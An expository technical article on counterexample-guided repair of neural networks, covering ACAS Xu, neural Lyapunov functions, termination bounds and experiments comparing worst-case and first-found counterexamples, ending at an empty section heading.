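# Choosing and weighting counterexamples when retraining neural networks

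## The retraining loop and the choices it leaves open

Counterexample-guided repair is a method for correcting a trained neural network that breaks a stated requirement. A search program looks for inputs on which the network breaks the requirement. A training procedure then adjusts the network's weights until it behaves correctly on those inputs, and the search runs again. The cycle ends when the search finds no more such inputs. Researchers have tried the method on networks for aircraft guidance and image recognition, and control theorists use a closely related method to prove that a machine such as a drone will settle where it should.

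Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) define the terms precisely in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*. A specification is a set of properties. Each property consists of a region of inputs and a set of outputs allowed there. The network satisfies a property if every input in the region produces an allowed output. A counterexample is an input in the region whose output is not allowed.

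### Two specifications

Much of the work on repair uses ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is nearby. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the design. The advice originally came from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which the networks compress to less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes in five numbers (the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft) and produces a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score, so the highest score marks the least recommended one. The previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used.

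Property φ2 applies when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or faster, whatever the angles. Under these conditions, the clear-of-conflict score must never be the highest of the five. Katz and colleagues checked φ2 on 36 networks and found counterexamples in 35 of them. Boetius and colleagues later counted 34 using other tools. The violations were acceptable behaviour, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even for a faraway intruder. Repair researchers still use φ2 as an exercise. Results on it indicate how well a method can enforce a property, but they are little evidence that aircraft became safer.

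A yes-or-no verdict on each input gives a training procedure very little to work with. A satisfaction function, written f_Sat, replaces the verdict with a number that is negative exactly when the output breaks the property. For φ2, Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, use

f_Sat(y) = max(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅) − y₁

where y₁ is the clear-of-conflict score and the other four belong to the turning advisories. Suppose a network gives clear of conflict a score of 1.2 and the next highest advisory 1.0. Then f_Sat is −0.2, and the violation size is 0.2. At another input the scores might be 3.0 and 1.0, a violation ten times as large. Either input is enough to show that the network breaks φ2, but they pull on the weights with different force once retraining begins.

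The second running example comes from control theory. Take a controller that swings a pendulum up and balances it. One way to prove that the pendulum will settle upright is to find a Lyapunov function: a function V of the system's state, usually shaped like a bowl, that is positive everywhere except at the target and falls at every step of every trajectory. No general recipe exists for deriving such a function by hand, so researchers train a neural network to serve as V. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, state the two conditions for a system that moves in discrete steps from a state x to a next state x′:

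V(x) > 0

V(x′) − V(x) ≤ −ε · V(x)

Both conditions must hold at every state in the region except the target. The constant ε is small and positive. With ε = 0.1, for example, V must fall by at least a tenth of its value at each step. V must also be exactly zero at the target, and its formula guarantees this regardless of training.

These conditions turn into satisfaction functions in much the same way as φ2. For the first, Dai and colleagues require V to exceed a small multiple of a weighted distance from the target, because their solver cannot handle a strict inequality. For the second, f_Sat is (1 − ε) · V(x) − V(x′), which depends on more than a single network's output because finding x′ means running the controller and the system's dynamics for one step. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) covers systems that move continuously, where the slope of V along the direction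 of motion replaces the difference between two steps.

### Searching for violations

With a satisfaction function f_Sat, the search for counterexamples becomes the problem of minimising f_Sat over the inputs in the region. If the minimum is zero or more, the property holds everywhere in the region. If it is negative, the input that attains it is the most-violating counterexample.

A verifier is a tool that finds a counterexample whenever one exists and otherwise proves that there is none. Many verifiers exploit the structure of ReLU networks, whose units pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network is a linear function and easy to minimise. These verifiers therefore search a tree of on-off patterns and discard branches that cannot contain a relevant counterexample. An optimal verifier continues until it has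 found the most-violating counterexample, while an early-exit verifier stops at the first input with a negative score. Boetius and colleagues obtained both kinds from a single program, ERAN, by changing only when it stops. Exiting early saves time only while counterexamples remain, because on a network that satisfies the property, both kinds must rule out the whole region before stopping.

A falsifier is faster but provides no proof. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random input in the region and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which f_Sat falls fastest. If a step leaves the region, PGD moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. Boetius and colleagues ran it from ten random starting points per search. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues built a falsifier that instead applies a general-purpose global optimiser to f_Sat and treats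 the network as a black box. Any counterexample a falsifier reports is real, since anyone can check it by running the network once. If it reports none, the region may still contain violations that the search missed.

### From infinitely many constraints to a short list

Repair has a second aim besides satisfying the specification, which is to keep the network good at its job. Boetius and colleagues combine the two in a constrained optimisation problem over the network's weights θ:

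minimise J(θ) subject to f_Sat(net_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in the region

Here J measures performance. It may be the ordinary training loss, or the distance between the new weights and the old. The difficulty lies in the word "every". The region of φ2 is a box in five dimensions with infinitely many points in it, and each point contributes a constraint of its own. Gradient descent cannot work through an infinite list, so the loop replaces it with a finite one:

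minimise J(θ) subject to f_Sat(net_θ(xᵢ)) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N

where x₁ to x_N are the counterexamples found so far. Retraining works on this smaller problem, usually by adding penalties for the remaining violations to the loss. The search then looks for a constraint that the shortened list left out and the new weights break. If it finds one, the list grows and the next round begins.

An optimal solution to the short problem is also optimal for the full problem if a verifier shows that it meets all the missing constraints. This is because the short problem has fewer constraints, so its lowest achievable J can't be higher than the full problem's. Boetius and colleagues prove this result for both local and global minima. The proof assumes that each round solves the short problem, which retraining by gradient descent does not guarantee.

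In a round on φ2, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues first run their falsifier, then continue training from the current weights on the original task plus the counterexamples, and check whether any of those counterexamples remain. If some do, they resume training with heavier penalties. They call the verifier only when the falsifier finds nothing more. If the verifier finds a counterexample, they start another round. Since the ACAS Xu training data are not public, they sample inputs at random and use the original network's scores as the correct answers. Yarbrough and colleagues use a simpler loop for Lyapunov functions. They train V on states spread across the region, verify it, add any counterexamples to the data and train again, until the verifier finds none.

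Choosing counterexamples means choosing which few of the infinitely many constraints the training will enforce. The others hold only if the network generalises. Dai and colleagues warn that gradient descent on a finite set of states can overfit to them and cause large violations elsewhere. Their version of the loop took 8.4 seconds on average for a pendulum, which has two state variables, but timed out after five days on a three-dimensional quadrotor drone, which has twelve. They suspect overfitting, because covering a twelve-dimensional space would take a huge number of samples. However, they call the comparison inconclusive.

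### What remains to choose

The formulation does not determine how to fill the list, including which violations to put on it. A search can supply the worst violation in the region, the first one it finds, or a selection from different parts of the region. The training can also use different violations from those the search returns. When Yarbrough and colleagues find a state at which V fails to fall, it is only the first such state found in that part of the region, so they run a local optimiser from there to reach a nearby worst case and train on that.

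The number of counterexamples per round varies just as much. Boetius and colleagues set every search tool to return a single counterexample, so that they could study the quality of counterexamples separately from their quantity. Dai and colleagues' solver collects a list of counterexamples while searching for the worst violation. Yarbrough and colleagues divide the region into the pieces on which V is linear and return a counterexample for each piece that fails. In one round for a pendulum, this produced fifteen counterexamples.

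These networks are continuous, so an input that clearly violates φ2 has neighbours that violate it too. Retraining on that input alone may correct the neighbours, or some may still violate φ2 in the next round. Adding training points around the counterexample is an attempt to correct the whole region at once.

The loop also leaves open how heavily a counterexample should count relative to the ordinary training data, which a penalty weight controls, and how long to keep it. In the finite problem above, old counterexamples stay permanently, and both groups working on Lyapunov functions accumulate theirs from round to round, so the training set grows. Dropping an old counterexample keeps the set small but also removes that constraint, so a later round can bring the violation back.

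### Three yardsticks

To say that one choice is better than another requires a measure, and three are in use. They do not always agree.

The simplest measure is the number of rounds before the loop ends. Running time also depends on how long each search and each retraining takes, so a slow search for the worst violation may reduce the number of rounds but increase the total time. Verification can be especially slow. In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed about 39 minutes per network, on average, to find a violation of φ2 in the 35 networks that had one. Comparing round counts also requires care when methods add different numbers of counterexamples per round, since a round with fifteen gives the training far more information than a round with one.

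The second yardstick is side effects, or changes in behaviour that the specification does not cover. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) object to retraining in general because it modifies a controller everywhere and may introduce new failures. They prefer to patch only the small cells of the input space that need a different action. This works for controllers that divide the input space into finitely many cells. For an image classifier, the natural measure of side effects is accuracy on a held-out test set. ACAS Xu has no public test set, so Boetius and colleagues compare the repaired network with the original on a grid of more than 24 million inputs per network, leaving out the counterexamples. They report how often the two networks give the same advisory, which they call accuracy, and the mean absolute error between the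 networks' scores.

A repair can do well on one of those two measures and badly on the other. On one ACAS Xu network, repair with an early-exit verifier left 99.5% of advisories unchanged, with a mean absolute error of 0.17. When the same repair began with a falsifier, the error was nearly the same, at 0.16, but only 14.5% of advisories were unchanged. Presumably the scores of several advisories lie so close together on that network that a slight shift reorders them. Conversely, in tests by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, a rival tool called nRepair preserved 87.6% of advisories at the median while its scores drifted by 1,996, because it is designed to preserve only the winning advisory. A study that reports only one measure can therefore miss most of the damage.

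Side effects matter less for Lyapunov functions. An ACAS Xu network already performed a task before its repair, whereas a network trained to be V only has to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions, and the losses in both control studies include only violations. Evidence from control is therefore relevant mainly to retraining rounds and the third yardstick.

The third criterion is performance on unseen violations, the counterexamples that were not in the retraining data. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) measure it as the gain in accuracy on a "generalization set" of inputs that are similar to the repaired ones but not among them. They call accuracy lost on dissimilar inputs "drawdown", which is one measure of side effects.

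### What a final proof settles

How much the third yardstick matters depends on how the loop ends. If it ends with a verifier proving that the minimum of f_Sat over the region is at least zero, then no input in the region violates the property, including inputs never used in training. Two methods that both reach such a proof therefore do equally well on unseen violations inside the region, but they can still differ outside it. In one experiment, Boetius and colleagues repaired a classifier of handwritten digits so that small changes to any of 25 chosen images would not alter its answer. The proof covers small changes to those 25 images but not to other images.

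A loop that ends because a falsifier found nothing gives much less assurance. Boetius and colleagues report that PGD generally failed to find counterexamples on the ACAS Xu networks, all of which violate φ2. A loop that relied on PGD alone would have stopped there before any retraining. On the digit classifier, PGD did find violations, but after it stopped finding them, the verifier's counterexamples often led to several more rounds. *SoundnessBench* (2024) includes 26 networks, 22 of which were deliberately trained to contain at least seven known counterexamples each that strong attacks cannot find. These hidden counterexamples tend to lie very close to the decision boundary, so the violations are probably small, but a violation of any size makes the property false.

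Even a proof holds only for the mathematical object that the verifier examined. Dai and colleagues verified their quadrotor using a neural network's approximation of its dynamics. In simulations with the original equations of motion, V sometimes rose, which violated the condition they had proved, although the drone still reached its target every time. The arithmetic a computer uses to run a network can also differ from the arithmetic the verifier assumed. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) planted faults that appear only under a particular numerical precision or order of operations, and the verifier MIPVerify missed several of them.

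## Why theory favours the worst violation

Some counterexamples constrain the weights far more than others. Boetius and colleagues use a problem with a single weight to show how much the choice of counterexample can matter.

### A repair that never finishes

The model computes θ − x. The property requires this output to be zero or more for every x between 0 and 1, and the performance measure J is |θ|, so training keeps θ as close to zero as the constraints permit:

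minimise |θ| subject to θ − x ≥ 0 for every x in [0, 1]

The answer is θ = 1. With no constraints yet, training gives θ = 0, and every positive x is a counterexample. The worst is x = 1, with a violation size of 1. An optimal verifier returns that point, retraining sets θ to 1, and the next search finds no counterexample.

An early-exit verifier may return any x above the current θ. Suppose it returns 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10 and 1/3, with the N-th counterexample equal to 1/2 − 1/(N + 2). All of these are genuine counterexamples. Each time, retraining raises θ to the new counterexample and no further, because J penalises any excess. θ therefore keeps rising without reaching 1/2, and the loop never ends. Nor does θ approach a correct value, because at θ = 1/2 half the region still violates the property, and the violation size at x = 1 is still 1/2.

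You can't tell this from the counterexamples that reach the training data. Their violation sizes are 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, 1/30 and so on, which looks like steady progress. But θ can't rise by more than the sum of these sizes, which stays below 1/2 however many rounds the loop runs.

A verifier is very unlikely to produce this sequence. If it picked x at random between θ and 1, the distance to 1 would halve on average in each round, and θ would converge to 1, the right answer. But θ would almost certainly never reach 1, because each new value would fall slightly short of it.

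### What a margin changes

Now suppose retraining satisfies each constraint with a margin δ, so that θ − xᵢ ≥ δ for every counterexample xᵢ on the list. A new counterexample always lies above the current θ, and the new θ must be at least δ above that counterexample, so each round raises θ by more than δ. No counterexamples remain once θ reaches 1, so the loop ends within ⌈1/δ⌉ rounds, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns.

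With δ = 0.1 the limit is ten rounds, but the sequence above supplies only three counterexamples. The first, 1/6, raises θ to about 0.267, so 1/4 is no longer a counterexample. The second, 3/10, raises θ to 0.4. The third is 9/22, the next member of the sequence above 0.4, and it raises θ to about 0.509. The rest of the sequence lies below 1/2, so it contains no more counterexamples. In the construction of Boetius and colleagues, the verifier then returns x = 1, and θ ends at 1.1.

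The best answer was 1, so the margin makes J worse by 0.1. In a real network, the margin similarly moves the weights a little further than the specification requires, with a risk of extra side effects. A smaller margin reduces this loss but weakens the guarantee, allowing up to 1,000 rounds when δ = 0.001. That limit is very pessimistic, since a verifier that picked its counterexamples at random would need fewer than eight rounds on average. The argument also assumes that every retraining satisfies the whole list, which penalty methods achieve only if the penalties are heavy enough.

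### Why worst points are corners

The worst violation in the example was at an end of the interval. Boetius and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that, for fixed weights, f_Sat is linear in the input x and that the region is a closed convex polytope (a bounded shape with flat sides, such as a box). A linear function on a polytope takes its lowest value at a corner, so the most-violating counterexample is always one of the polytope's finitely many corners.

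Eventually, the search must return a corner that is already on the list. Retraining has just made the weights satisfy the constraint at that corner, so f_Sat is zero or more there. Since f_Sat is lowest at that corner, it is zero or more across the whole region, and the loop stops. This argument does not hold for an early-exit verifier, because it can return interior points, and there are infinitely many of them.

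The theorem covers linear regression, linear support vector machines and deep networks without non-linear units, whatever J measures. The guarantee can be weak in high dimensions, though, because the number of corners grows exponentially. A five-dimensional box has 32 corners, but a box around a 28-by-28-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴, or roughly 10²³⁶. The result is more useful in low dimensions, where it identifies the points to train on before any search. A linear model with one input needs only the two ends of its interval, so Boetius and colleagues included both from the start and solved the problem once. This repaired more of their database-index models than two counterexample-guided tools did.

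A single ReLU or sigmoid neuron is nonlinear, but as one input increases and the others stay fixed, its output either never falls or never rises. This guarantees that on a box, at least one worst point is a corner. Any worst point can be slid along the first axis, in the direction in which f_Sat does not rise, until it meets a side of the box, and then along each of the other axes in the same way. It ends at a corner, where its score is no higher than at the start, so the corner is also a worst point. Many points can tie for worst where a ReLU is flat, so the proof assumes that the verifier returns a corner in such cases. This assumption is mild because sliding turns any worst point into a corner.

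The argument can fail with just two neurons in a hidden layer. If one outputs max(0, x − c) and the other max(0, c − x), their sum is |x − c|, which is lowest at c, and c can be anywhere inside the region. Retraining can move c, so the search may keep finding new worst points and never return to one on the list. Boetius and colleagues therefore leave open whether choosing worst points guarantees that the loop terminates for deep networks on bounded regions, and *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repeats that the loop has no general guarantee of termination.

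Repair that uses the worst counterexamples can fail when the input region is unbounded. Boetius and colleagues construct a small network with one adjustable weight and the whole real line as its input region. The best weight is −1, but training starts from a positive weight and each worst counterexample raises it by at least 1, so the weight moves further from −1 in every round.

### How many rounds convex optimisation allows

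A guarantee that the loop ends does not say when. For that, the best results come from convex optimisation, where the same loop is much older. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, add the worst violation to the list in each round and stop when it is no larger than a tolerance V_tol. They prove that this takes at most

(RG/V_tol + 1)ⁿ rounds

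where n is the number of variables, which in repair are the network's weights. The proof needs an exact search for the worst violation. It also assumes that all permitted weights lie in a ball of radius R, and that moving the weights by one unit changes any constraint by at most G. It does not need convexity, which matters only for solving the short problem in each round.

The proof measures how far apart successive solutions must lie. In each round before the last, the current weights violate the new constraint by more than V_tol. All later weights satisfy that constraint, so its value has changed by more than V_tol, and the weights must have moved by more than V_tol/G. No two solutions can be closer together than this, and a ball has room for only so many points at that spacing. (The volume calculation in fact gives 2RG/V_tol inside the bracket. The published formula drops the 2, which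 makes no difference to how the bound behaves.)

The same proof works for a margin, with δ in place of V_tol. Even if an early-exit verifier returns a counterexample with a tiny violation, later weights must satisfy that constraint by a margin of δ. The constraint's value therefore changes by more than δ, and the solutions are at least δ/G apart. The bound holds whichever counterexample the verifier returns. For the one-weight example, the corrected formula gives 1/δ + 1, almost exactly the earlier limit. A tolerance allows violations of up to V_tol to remain in the finished network, whereas a margin removes them all, provided that some permitted weights can satisfy the property with room to spare.

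So a guarantee is possible without an exact worst-case search, even for a deep network, as long as its weights stay within bounds and every retraining succeeds. But the bound is too large to be of practical use for such a network. Its exponent is the number of weights and biases, which is 13,305 for an ACAS Xu network. Even if the term in brackets were only 2, the bound would have about 4,000 digits.

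Mutapcic and Boyd report that the loop takes vastly fewer rounds in practice. When they designed an array of 40 antennas to tolerate position errors, the loop met a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ in 20 rounds and had a very good design after 10. They also compared an exact search with one accurate only to about 10%, on a problem with 50 variables and 100 uncertain constraints. The exact search converged faster, but it also added more constraints per round because it found every violated one, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of finding worse violations.

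A sharper bound is available if the problem is convex. Joachims, Finley and Yu (2009), in *Cutting-Plane Training of Structural SVMs*, train models that choose a complex output, such as the parse tree of a sentence, by giving every possible output a score that is linear in the weights. The correct output must beat each wrong one by a set amount. This creates a constraint for every wrong output, often exponentially many, so the training algorithm adds only the most violated constraint in each round. It finishes within

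⌈log₂(Δ/4R²C)⌉ + ⌈16R²C/ε⌉ rounds

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Here ε is the violation that the user will tolerate, and must be at most 4R²C. Δ is the largest loss for a wrong output, C sets how heavily training errors count against keeping the weights small, and R now stands for the greatest distance between the features of a correct output and those of a wrong one. Neither the number of training examples nor the number of weights appears in the formula.

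This proof gives the clearest reason to prefer large violations. Each added constraint raises the lowest achievable objective, which can never exceed CΔ. A constraint that the current solution violates by γ raises this minimum by at least γ²/(8R²) if γ is at most 4R²C, so halving the violation cuts the guaranteed increase to a quarter. While the objective is still far from its final value, at least one constraint must have a large violation, and an exact search will find it.

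If the algorithm accepted any constraint with a violation above ε, the same reasoning would guarantee progress of only ε²/8R² per round, and the limit on rounds would become 8R²CΔ/ε². With R, C and Δ all equal to 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 80,000 rounds, compared with about 1,600 for the worst constraint. Both figures are upper limits, so they do not prove that an arbitrary choice is fifty times slower. In practice, Joachims and colleagues typically have fewer than a few hundred constraints at the end, even with hundreds of thousands of training examples.

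They also give an example in which the number of rounds does grow in proportion to 1/ε. After k rounds, every constraint not yet on the list has the same violation, 1/(k + 1), so no way of choosing among them could help.

Finding the most violated constraint sometimes takes too much computation. *Training Structural SVMs When Exact Inference Is Intractable* (Finley and Joachims, 2008) compares greedy searches, which examine too few outputs and can miss the worst, with relaxed searches, which examine a larger set that includes impossible outputs. The relaxed searches had theoretical advantages and were more robust in the paper's experiments. A falsifier such as PGD resembles a greedy search because it can stop at a mild violation and miss a severe one.

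### Choosing the weights instead of the counterexample

The one-weight repair stalls because the verifier returns a point where θ is only slightly in violation, and retraining then moves θ only just far enough to fix it. Having the verifier return the worst violation removes the first cause, and requiring a margin during retraining removes the second. Some researchers in control theory use a stronger remedy than a margin, placing each new candidate in the middle of the remaining possibilities.

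Suppose θ must lie between 0 and 1.5. The first candidate is the midpoint, 0.75. Any counterexample, however mild, rules out every value up to 0.75, so the next midpoint is above 1.125 and satisfies the property. Again, |θ| is larger than necessary.

The same idea works for a Lyapunov function V built as a weighted sum of r fixed functions, because each counterexample gives a linear constraint on the r weights. If that constraint cuts through the centre of the set of weights still possible, it removes a fixed share of the set. *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (2018) derives limits on the number of rounds that grow with r² or with r, depending on how one measures the remaining set. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) gives the second limit as r · log(a/b) / log(9/8), where a is the size of the initial range for each weight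 and b is the size at which the search stops. For ten weights and a range that shrinks a thousandfold, the limit is about 590 rounds.

Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2022), in *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples*, use a cutting-plane argument of this kind to keep a loop from running for ever. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) applies a centre-based method to systems controlled by a neural network, but the Lyapunov function is not a deep network. The method does not transfer directly to deep networks, because there a counterexample does not cut the set of possible weights along a flat surface.

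### Minimal counterexamples in program synthesis

Program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a specification, uses the same loop, and its theory seems at first to contradict the one-weight example. In *Are There Good Mistakes?*, Jha and Seshia (2014) treat a program as the set of behaviours it allows and number the possible behaviours 0, 1, 2 and so on. A counterexample is a behaviour that the candidate program allows but the specification forbids. They ask whether a verifier that always returns the lowest-numbered counterexample lets the loop find programs it could not find with arbitrary ones. Boetius and colleagues note that, with a suitable ordering, this minimal counterexample is the most-violating one.

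Jha and Seshia prove that the loop can learn the same classes of programs whether the verifier returns minimal or arbitrary counterexamples. Given an arbitrary counterexample numbered c, the learner can find the minimal one by proposing a program that allows only behaviour 0, then one that allows only behaviour 1, and so on, until the verifier rejects a program whose behaviour the original candidate also allowed. This takes finitely many extra queries because only finitely many numbers lie below c.

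Neither step is available in the one-weight repair. Infinitely many inputs lie between θ and 1, and retraining produces only the best weights for the current list, never a probe. The theorem also doesn't address speed, and the extra queries are exactly the rounds that a better verifier would save. Jha and Seshia's example involves learning a small rectangle on a grid of whole numbers, with counterexamples ordered by their distance from the centre. The four minimal counterexamples (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0) are enough to determine its edges.

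Another rule does change what the loop can learn. If the verifier may return only counterexamples smaller than some correct behaviour seen earlier, a learner with limited memory can find some programs it otherwise couldn't, but it can no longer find some others. For instance, if the correct program allows every number up to some limit, all counterexamples are larger than all correct behaviours, so the verifier can never return one. Jha and Seshia (2017), in *A theory of formal synthesis via inductive learning*, show that a learner with unlimited memory gains no programs under this rule and still loses some.

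For a finite class of programs, they also prove that no rule for choosing counterexamples can guarantee identifying the correct program with fewer counterexamples than the teaching dimension of the class. This is the number of examples that a teacher who already knows the correct program would need to single it out in the hardest case.

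## Worst violation or first one found: what experiments measured

The theory gives reasons to train on the worst violation, but for deep networks it does not show how many rounds this saves or whether the saving justifies a slower search. Boetius and colleagues measured both by repairing the same networks once with an optimal verifier and once with an early-exit verifier.

### One verifier with two stopping rules

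Both verifiers were versions of ERAN, which passes the search to a mixed-integer solver, an optimiser that can handle on-off decisions such as whether each ReLU is active. For ACAS Xu, ERAN also divides the input region into smaller boxes and searches several at once. An early-exit search ends when any box yields a counterexample, but an optimal search has to process every box, since any remaining box may contain a worse violation.

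Each search returned one counterexample, and the same retraining procedure removed it in both sets of repairs. The sets therefore differed only in which counterexample the verifier returned and how long the search took.

The experiments covered four tasks. The ACAS Xu repairs enforced φ2 on the 34 networks that violate it. Each digit repair protected the classifier against changes of up to 0.03 per pixel in a different group of 25 images. The third task used a network with 20 hidden units that predicts whether two moving particles will collide, and each repair covered ten inputs. The fourth used networks that predict which of 304 blocks in a sorted database contains a given number, and the predictions had to be within one block of the truth. Each repair had a time limit of three hours for ACAS Xu and the digits, and one hour for the other two tasks.

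| Task | Repairs attempted | Success, optimal | Success, early exit | Median accuracy, optimal | Median accuracy, early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 34 | 82% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 50 | 96% | 100% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| Particle collisions | 100 | 90% | 90% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| Database index | 50 | 92% | 92% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

### Fewer rounds but longer searches

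On the ACAS Xu and digit networks, the optimal verifier needed fewer rounds more often than not, as the theory suggests, but early exit finished sooner in most cases. The optimal verifier also tended to need fewer rounds in the particle-collision repairs, but that network is so small that total times rarely differed by more than 30 seconds. On the database networks, the number of rounds did not vary.

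The optimal verifier's longer searches put it at a disadvantage. Suppose an early-exit search takes one minute, an optimal search ten minutes and retraining one minute. A round then takes two minutes with early exit and eleven with the optimal verifier, so the optimal verifier saves time only if it needs fewer than two rounds for every eleven with early exit. Both also spend time on the final proof.

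Repair with the optimal verifier succeeded on 28 of the 34 ACAS Xu networks and ran out of time on the other six. Repair with early exit also succeeded on those six, leaving between 97.5% and 99.5% of their advisories unchanged. On the two smaller tasks, the success rates were equal, and some repairs failed because retraining could not remove the counterexamples.

Boetius and colleagues saw no sign of the endless repair that an early-exit verifier can cause in theory. None of the failed repairs ran for an exceptionally large number of rounds. They leave open why the loop ended quickly. Their retraining used a margin of 0.0001, but the guarantee a margin gives is far too weak to explain this for networks of this size.

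The choice of verifier made almost no difference to side effects. The median accuracies in the table differ by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, they cover only the tasks that every method repaired, which excludes six ACAS Xu networks that could not be repaired with the optimal verifier. Neither verifier consistently kept the scores of repaired ACAS Xu networks closer to the originals. The mean absolute error was 0.10 with the optimal verifier and 0.15 with early exit on one network, but 0.22 and 0.14 on another.

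One ACAS Xu repair that began with a falsifier has a reported accuracy of 14.5%, which stands out from all the other figures and may be a misprint.

### Large violations from a fast search

A falsifier can offer some of the benefit of the worst violation without taking as long as an exhaustive search. In a further set of digit repairs, Boetius and colleagues began with PGD and switched to the early-exit verifier only when PGD found no more violations. PGD was about ten times faster than the early-exit verifier but could still find larger violations. A plausible reason is that PGD keeps moving towards larger violations after it has found one, while an early-exit verifier stops as soon as f_Sat is negative.

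Starting with PGD was the fastest method in 70% of the 50 digit repairs. The early-exit verifier alone was fastest in 26%, and the optimal verifier alone was never fastest. However, PGD generally found no counterexamples on the ACAS Xu networks.

The falsifier built by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues had nearly the opposite results. Its search time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. On digit images, which have 784 inputs, it was no faster than the early-exit verifier and tended to find smaller violations. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, it searched about ten times faster than the verifier and often reduced the number of rounds. The gain in total time was still smaller than Boetius and colleagues had expected. In some repairs the falsifier added rounds, and in others it made the verifier's last searches slower than with the verifier alone.

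That last effect complicates any attempt to rank counterexamples by violation size. Each counterexample changes the weights, which determine how hard the network is to verify, so a counterexample that saves a round may still lengthen the final proof. Boetius and colleagues do not identify which properties of a counterexample cause this, and they recommend more research. To improve the accuracy of the repaired network, they suggest tuning the initial penalty weight instead of changing the search tool.

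### Worst-case points for power grids

Electrical engineers have studied worst violations on a different problem, called optimal power flow. Grid operators must repeatedly calculate how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without exceeding physical limits. A neural network can predict the answer from the demand at each point of the grid far faster than a conventional solver, but it may predict an output higher than a generator can deliver. The excess is the violation size.

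Ordinary testing can badly underestimate the worst violation. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) used a mixed-integer solver to find the exact worst case, which was up to ten times larger than conventional methods had estimated. The worst cases lay at the boundary of the range of demands used in training. Similarly, the worst points for linear models are corners, although nothing guarantees this for a deep network. Training on a wider range of demands than the network would face in operation reduced the worst violations.

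*Closing the Loop* (2022) proposed using such a solver to decide where to collect more training data. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2023) tested this idea in *Enriching Neural Network Training Dataset to Improve Worst-Case Performance Guarantees*, using four standard model grids with 39 to 162 buses, the points where generators, loads and lines connect. They paused training every 200 iterations to find the demand that caused the worst generator violation. They then ran a second search to estimate how far from that point violations remained nearly as large, and drew new training points from the surrounding box. Computing the correct generator settings for the new points would have been slow, so training at these points used only a penalty for violating the grid's physical constraints.

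This added 1,000 points at a time. The comparison network instead received 2,000 extra random points before training, to keep the datasets similar in size. The violations below are in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit of electrical power. The average error was measured on demands that neither network had seen.

| Grid | Worst violation, random points | Worst violation, worst-case points | Average error, random points | Average error, worst-case points |
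|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 6.08 MVA | 4.18 MVA | 0.56% | 0.52% |
| 57 buses | 1,280 MVA | 304 MVA | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 118 buses | 1,879 MVA | 600 MVA | 0.36% | 0.35% |
| 162 buses | 7,552 MVA | 5,212 MVA | 1.4% | 1.2% |

The worst violation fell by 31% to 76%, and the average error fell slightly too. The region of large violations around the worst point also shrank on every grid, so the improvement extended beyond that single input. But the remaining violations were severe. On the 57-bus grid, the remaining violation of 304 MVA is more than a fifth of the maximum total load.

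These results show that points near the worst violation are more useful than the same number of random points. Many of the random points probably violated nothing, so the results do not show that a severe violation is more useful than a mild one. They also do not separate the value of the worst point from the value of sampling around it.

An earlier experiment comes closer to comparing severe with ordinary violations. In *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) put the violation into the training loss instead of adding data. They penalized one network for generator violations at its ordinary training points and another for the worst violation anywhere in the input region, which a solver recomputed at each iteration. To obtain a gradient, they kept the on-off pattern of the ReLUs fixed at the worst point, which turned the search into a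 linear problem that the training program could differentiate.

On the 118-bus grid, a standard network had a worst violation of 8,679 megawatts (MW). Penalising violations at the training points raised this to 9,069 MW, while penalising the worst case instead reduced it to 4,659 MW. All three networks had the same average error, 0.42%. On the 39-bus grid, the standard network's worst violation was 42 MW. The training-point penalty left this unchanged, while the worst-case penalty removed all violations.

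The ordinary penalty did better on a simplified, linear version of the power-flow problem, where it reduced the worst violation on all four grids, though by less than the worst-case penalty did. It also gave the lowest average error on all four, slightly lower than the worst-case penalty's. Its effect on the worst case was probably weak because it is averaged over thousands of training points, so one extreme input has little effect on it, especially if that input is not among them.

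Finding the worst case was slow here too. Training with the worst-case penalty took one to two hours, compared with three to five minutes for a standard network. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis also tried a shorter procedure, adjusting a finished network to reduce its worst violation while discouraging changes to the weights that mattered most for its original task. This added 10 to 15 minutes and cut the worst violation by 20% to 30% on the two largest grids. Beyond 25 iterations, the average error on the 118-bus grid rose substantially for little further gain, and the worst violation on the 162-bus grid began to rise.

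### Replacing the exact search with a bound

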